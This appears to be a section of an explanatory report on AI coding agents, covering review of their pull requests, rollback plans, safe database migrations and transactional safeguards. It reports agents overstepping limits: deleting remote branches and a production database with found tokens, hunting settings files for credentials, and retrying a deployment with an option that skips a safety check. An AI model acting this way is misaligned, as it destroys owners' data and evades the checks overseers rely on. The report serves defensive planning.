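| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

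He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. On a favourable reading, quality held up, perhaps because the automated reviewers found the problems people would have found. In the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, which is evidence against a surge of obvious faults.

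The less favourable reading is that reverts are a poor measure of quality. When fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults, and developers can repair a fault without reverting the change that caused it. The number of reverts per developer rose, but rapid growth in pull requests lowered the share that were reverts. Bug-fix pull requests grew faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

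He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out a gradual decline. The data support this cautious conclusion better than a firm claim of harm or of no harm. When people did review AI-written changes, they didn't just approve them automatically. After the goal was set, those changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author.

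### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a program, often built on a language model, that reads a pull request and comments on it. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared 281 pull requests from AI agents that only automated reviewers had commented on with 1,176 that only people had commented on. Projects merged 45.20% of the first group and 68.37% of the second.

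Projects closed 98 pull requests in the first group without merging them. In 60.2% of these, no more than 30% of the comments raised an important problem, such as a crash, a security flaw or a design fault. The researchers conclude that automated reviewers should assist people rather than replace them.

The merge rates don't establish this. Maintainers may never look at a change they don't want, so it has only automated comments when they close it. Ehsani and colleagues found no meaningful human engagement in 38% of unmerged pull requests, which suggests that this is common. A low merge rate may therefore reflect maintainers' lack of interest in the changes rather than poor comments.

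In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best automated reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before a merge and 64.2% of those they had found only afterwards, counting its top five comments on each pull request. The second figure is good evidence that automated review can add to human review, because those bugs had already been merged. Both figures exclude bugs that nobody has found yet.

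The automated reviewers did worse on pull requests that were large, mixed several kinds of change, or fixed bugs, and on faults that depended on distant code. The rounding fix is small, but it has the other three difficulties. More computation helped. Raising a model's reasoning effort from low to high could improve its score from 36% to 57%, but at about 23 times the cost.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that people comment on a wider range of things than AI reviewers do. More than 95% of the AI comments were about defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked questions to understand the change, discussed testing and shared knowledge of the project. Code grew more in length and complexity when developers adopted suggestions from AI reviewers than when they adopted suggestions from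 people.

An automated reviewer that can search the whole repository might find the refund script in the rounding example. The diff doesn't show whether the user wanted a new version of the currency library, so the reviewer also needs the user's original request.

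## What rollback plan should come before wider write access?

Before an agent gets permission to push, merge or deploy, somebody should write down how to undo the worst damage that permission allows, then test those steps. For pushes, a second copy of the branches is enough to recover from most problems. For a live database, the plan needs a backup that the agent's credentials can't delete and that a person has successfully restored.

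### Restoration, compensation and permanent loss

A person can undo some effects of an agent's actions exactly, such as the deletion of a branch whose commits survive in another copy of the repository. Other effects need a compensating action, such as the release of a corrected version of a faulty package. The rest are permanent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if it would cost too much, so the classification depends partly on the owner's resources. For example, a shop might be able to rebuild a lost table of orders from paper invoices but decide that it isn't worth the work.

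One action often has effects in more than one case:

| Action | Exact restoration | Compensating action | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local commit | Move the branch back | None needed | None |
| Merged change | Revert the files | Release the program again without the change | Whatever the change did to users in the meantime |
| Force-push | Push the old commits from another copy | Help colleagues who built on the new history | Commits that no copy contains |
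| Deleted remote branch | Push the branch from another copy | Reopen the pull requests that used it | Commits that no copy contains |
| Published package | None | Publish a fixed version and withdraw the faulty one | Harm on machines that installed it |
| Migration that drops a column | Values in the latest backup | Rebuild newer values from other records | Newer values with no other record |
| Deleted database | Data in the latest backup | Rebuild newer data from other records | Newer data with no other record |
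| Leaked key | None | Revoke the key and issue a new one | Secrecy of anything someone read with it |

Recovering from a bad force-push depends on finding a copy of the repository that still has the overwritten commits. If the agent force-pushes over a colleague's commits without fetching them first, its reflog can't help because those commits were never on its machine. The colleague's machine still has them. It's safest to push them from there under a new branch name and compare the two versions before changing the original branch again.

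Compensating actions are less dependable than restoring a copy. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. For example, revoking a leaked key requires an account that can administer keys. If the live website uses the same key, revoking it takes the site down until someone installs a replacement. Revoking the key may still be the right choice if a stranger is already using it, and the team should decide in advance whether to accept the outage in that case.

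### Undoing a merged change

The usual way to undo a commit on a shared branch is `git revert`, which adds a new commit with the opposite change. `git reset` moves the branch back, and the team then has to force-push the result. jpaul.me's *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?* recommends reverting commits that others may have, resetting only those that have stayed local, and assuming when unsure that others have them.

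Suppose an agent's branch has two commits. Commit A adds the function `roundInvoice`, and commit B makes `invoice.ts` call it. The team merges the branch into `main` with merge commit M, and customers then report wrong totals.

If someone resets `main` to the commit before M and force-pushes, a colleague who has already pulled M still has it. Their `main` is now ahead of the remote, so their next ordinary push can put M back. The force-push also removes any work pushed after M from the remote branch. A revert avoids both problems because it is a new commit that colleagues pull like any other.

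To revert a merge commit M, the user must use the `-m` option to choose which of its two parents to keep. `git revert -m 1 M` keeps the first parent, which is normally `main` as it stood before the merge, and creates a new commit, R.

The revert causes a problem if the agent improves its branch and the team merges it again. M is still in the history, so Git treats A and B as already merged, even though R removed their changes. If the agent has added commit C, which makes `refund.ts` call `roundInvoice`, the second merge brings in only C. `refund.ts` then calls a function that `main` doesn't have, and Git may report no conflict.

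jpaul.me says the second merge brings in nothing, which is true only if the branch has no new commits. The recommended remedy is still right: revert R first, which restores A and B, and then merge the branch to add C. Teams that squash each branch into a single commit before merging mostly avoid this problem. Their `main` has no link to A and B, so a second merge brings in all three commits.

SE-ML lists `git reset --hard HEAD~1` as the remedy for a bad last commit. This command suits an agent's own unpushed branch when the folder has no other uncommitted work, but on a shared `main` it causes the trouble described above.

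The revert also has to go through a release before it helps customers, and it doesn't repair data that the faulty version has already changed.

### A migration that drops a column

A database migration is a script that changes how a database stores its data. Suppose a shop keeps order totals in dollars, in a column called `total`. An agent decides to store whole cents instead and writes this migration for PostgreSQL, a common database:

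```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN total_cents integer;
UPDATE orders SET total_cents = CAST(total AS integer) * 100;
ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN total;
```

The second line rounds to whole dollars before converting to cents, so an order for $1.58 becomes 200 cents instead of 158. The tests pass because they start with an empty database. The shop's last backup ran at 2:00, the migration runs at 10:00, and someone notices the wrong totals at 10:30.

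Reverting the code makes things worse because the old program reads `total`, which no longer exists, so every page that shows an order now fails. Adding the column again doesn't restore its contents, and nobody can calculate them from the new column, because 200 cents could stand for any amount from $1.50 to $2.49.

Restoring the whole backup over the live database would recover the old totals but erase every order since 2:00. It's better to restore the backup into a separate database and copy back only the `total` values, matching them by order number. Orders placed between 2:00 and 10:00 aren't in the backup, so someone has to rebuild their totals from the payment company's records. Orders placed after 10:00 should be correct if the new program calculates cents properly.

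A safer order of work, which developers often call "expand and contract", keeps the old column until nothing needs it:

1. **Add the new column.** The migration adds `total_cents` and leaves `total` alone. To undo this, someone drops the new column, which is still empty.
2. **Write to both.** A new release saves each order's total in both columns but still reads `total`. Doing this before the copy means that no order can slip in between and miss the new column.
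3. **Copy and compare.** A script fills in `total_cents` for old orders, and a query then counts the rows where it differs from `total` times 100. In the example, this query would expose the rounding mistake while the correct values still exist.
4. **Switch over.** The next release reads `total_cents` but keeps writing both columns. If it has a fault, the team can go back to the previous release, because `total` is still up to date.
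5. **Wait.** The waiting period should cover every job that might use the old column. If the shop runs a refund report once a month, a week is too short.
6. **Back up, test the backup and drop the column.** The team first releases a version that no longer uses `total`. It then makes a backup, restores it into a separate database and checks the totals there. Only then does someone drop the column.

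An agent can write the scripts for all six steps, but a person should run the last one. Database permissions can help enforce this. In PostgreSQL, only a table's owner or an administrator can drop its columns, so the agent can work through an account that reads and writes rows but doesn't own the table.

This takes several releases, while the agent's version took one. The extra work isn't worth it for a column that holds nothing of value or a test database that a script can rebuild.

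### Production databases that agents have reached

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. The log includes cases where an agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, or attempted migrations against a production database. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone restored the branches or whether the migrations changed any data.

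In two cases that Anthropic adapted from the log, the agents had credentials that let them attempt more than the user wanted. In one, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches. The agent searched for remote branches matching a pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only local branches. In the other, a deployment failed a safety check, and the agent retried it with an option that skips the check.

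The loss at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, is better documented. In April 2026, according to its founder, Crane, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. A volume is the disk storage that Railway attaches to a program. The deletion took nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

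Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call Railway's API. Crane says the token was for managing custom domains, but it could also delete volumes. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but deletions through the API took effect immediately.

PocketOS had backups, but the agent's credentials gave it access to them. Railway still recovered all the data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer says the data came from disaster backups that Railway keeps for itself. The agent's token evidently didn't give access to those.

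Other customers couldn't rely on the same recovery. One lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab says Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

Even that delay wouldn't protect the shop's `total` column. The customer who asked about disaster backups had accidentally deleted the contents of a database with an SQL command, and a reply said this was very different from the PocketOS scenario. The hosting provider can see and delay the deletion of a volume, but a command inside the database looks to it like ordinary use, so the owner needs backups of the data itself.

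The July 2026 reports about GPT-5.6 also include a lost database. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Accidentally Deletes User Files* quotes the developer Bruno Lemos, who wrote that the model "just deleted my entire production database" while he was using full access mode. The article doesn't mention a backup or explain how the agent reached the database, so the case adds little evidence about recovery.

### Writing and rehearsing the plan

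A useful plan can fit on one page. For the shop, it might read:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What can the agent affect? | The website, the orders database and all remote branches |
| What is the restore point? | An hourly database backup in a separate account, and the previous release of the website |
| Who restores it? | The developer on call, with an account that the agent can't use |
| How long does it take? | 50 minutes at the last rehearsal |
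| What triggers it? | A missing table, or order totals that disagree with payment records |
| When did someone last rehearse it? | 2 September |

The first answer should describe what the agent's credentials can do, including any it could find on the machine. PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had meant for that job. In a case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. Before filling in the plan, the owner should look for tokens in the same places and check what each one allows.

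The time between backups determines how much new data a failure can destroy. According to Railway's *Backups*, the provider can keep daily backups of a volume for 6 days, weekly backups for 27 days, and monthly backups for 89 days. A shop with only daily backups could lose almost a full day of orders. If nobody noticed a rounding mistake for a week, every daily copy would contain it. Adding weekly and monthly backups makes it more likely that a copy from before the mistake survives, but the shop could still lose almost a day of orders.

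At least one backup should be beyond the agent's reach, in a separate account whose password or token isn't on any machine where the agent runs. A service can copy data into that account without permission to delete older copies. Keeping backups with the database's provider is convenient, but a single powerful token may then give access to both.

Setting the rollback trigger in advance avoids an argument during an outage. Once it is met, the first step should be to stop the agent, because agents often carry on after causing harm and might overwrite something that recovery needs. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* points out that a request to a remote service may have taken effect even if it returned an error. If a request to publish a package times out, for example, the registry may still have published it, so someone should check before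 anyone tries again.

A rehearsal should restore the backup into an empty database, since practising on the live one risks causing the accident it is meant to prepare for. The person on call times the restore, compares the number of orders with the live system, and runs the program against the restored copy. These checks would show the owner if the backup was missing a table, which can happen even when the backup job reports success every night. SE-ML suggests tracking how long it takes to return to a known-good state. If that time grows with the database, the owner should update the plan with the new figure.

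### The undo that each permission requires

Each wider permission needs its own undo, in addition to those for the narrower ones:

| Permission | Undo that should already work | What to keep from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Edit files | A committed starting point and copies of ignored files | The place where those copies are |
| Commit | The starting commit's identifier and a remote copy of the history | The right to rewrite the remote copy |
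| Push to its own branch | A second copy of all remote branches, and steps for revoking a leaked key | Force-pushes to other branches and their deletion |
| Merge | A revert that someone has practised, including a second merge | The right to change branch protection |
| Deploy | The previous release and a tested database backup | Accounts that can delete backups or drop columns |

The rollback plan for push access should include key revocation because a push can publish a secret even if nobody merges the branch. If merging to `main` triggers a deployment, the safeguards in the last two rows both apply.

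Rolling back a deployment requires a previous release that is easy to find and still works with the current database. A Git tag, a permanent name for a commit, can mark that release. jpaul.me recommends adding one before an agent makes a large change and notes that an ordinary push doesn't upload tags. Even with a tag, the shop's previous release would have failed after the agent's original migration.

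These requirements are stricter than many small teams' current practice, which may let human developers deploy without a rehearsed restore. People delete databases too, but an agent can act within seconds of finding a token, before anyone has time to ask what it is doing. A team that can't yet meet the requirement in the last row can let the agent prepare a release and have a person deploy it.

### Treating an agent's task as a transaction

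Some researchers want the software around the agent to handle much of this automatically. They borrow the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes takes effect completely or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies this idea to a whole task. The task's effects become visible only after the required steps and checks succeed. Otherwise, the system rolls them back or compensates for them.

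The saga, a rollback method from 1987, pairs each step with a compensating action. *POLAR* (2026) describes two recent agent systems that build on ideas like this. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions when it plans the work, and the system runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions it has taken, and a separate undo agent reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse.

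Compensation alone can't take back a message. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts actions before they run. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings at once because it can cancel them, though perhaps for a fee. It holds the email until the whole transaction is ready to commit. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email. A coding agent could handle a release the same way, creating a branch and adding a column at once but publishing the package only at the end.

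The researchers tested this with messages that should never go out because the task around them had failed or lost its purpose. Each method faced 500 of them:

| Method | Messages sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the steps | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the message wrongly labelled as reversible or otherwise misclassified | 300 |

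Every method delivered all 500 valid messages, so Atomix didn't reach zero by blocking everything. Two older transaction methods also reached zero, but needed 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

Atomix had less of an advantage in ordinary recovery. On customer service tasks where 30% of tool calls failed, it finished 57% cleanly (17 of 30), compared with 53% (16 of 30) for restoring a checkpoint and at most 7% for the other methods. The researchers left out software engineering benchmarks because they wanted tasks that change outside systems, so these results are indirect evidence about coding agents.

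Chen and colleagues tested Cordon, which also holds messages back, on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect. Cordon stopped all 45, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. The researchers designed both the workflows and the stand-ins, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

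These systems all control only the actions that pass through them, which is a serious weakness for coding agents. An agent with an unrestricted shell and a token can contact a hosting provider directly, much as PocketOS's agent called Railway's API. Limiting the token works even when the agent bypasses the transaction system.

Labels can also be wrong, as the 300 mistaken messages show. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, such as publishing a package and emailing customers, one may succeed and the other fail. Mohammadi and colleagues say no software layered on top of the tools can prevent this, because prevention would require the package registry and the mail server to coordinate. Atomix records which action went out so that a person can deal with the rest.

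Rollback is also rare in research on agents that keep information between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on such agents and found some form of rollback in 27, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information. Most of these works are research on memory, so the 6% share is not an estimate of how many coding tools offer rollback. The count is also imprecise, since in a check on part of the collection, two people agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had marked as offering rollback.

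The total of 27 also groups together restoring an agent's stored facts, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing effects on outside systems. Recovering a deleted production database requires the last of these, which the researchers say is rarer than the total suggests.

Ding and colleagues also point out that reverting a commit doesn't revert a coding agent's memory of it. If the shop restores its `total` column but the agent's notes still describe orders as using only `total_cents`, the agent may write code in the next session for a column that no longer exists. Whoever restores the code and the database should correct the agent's notes before restarting the agent.
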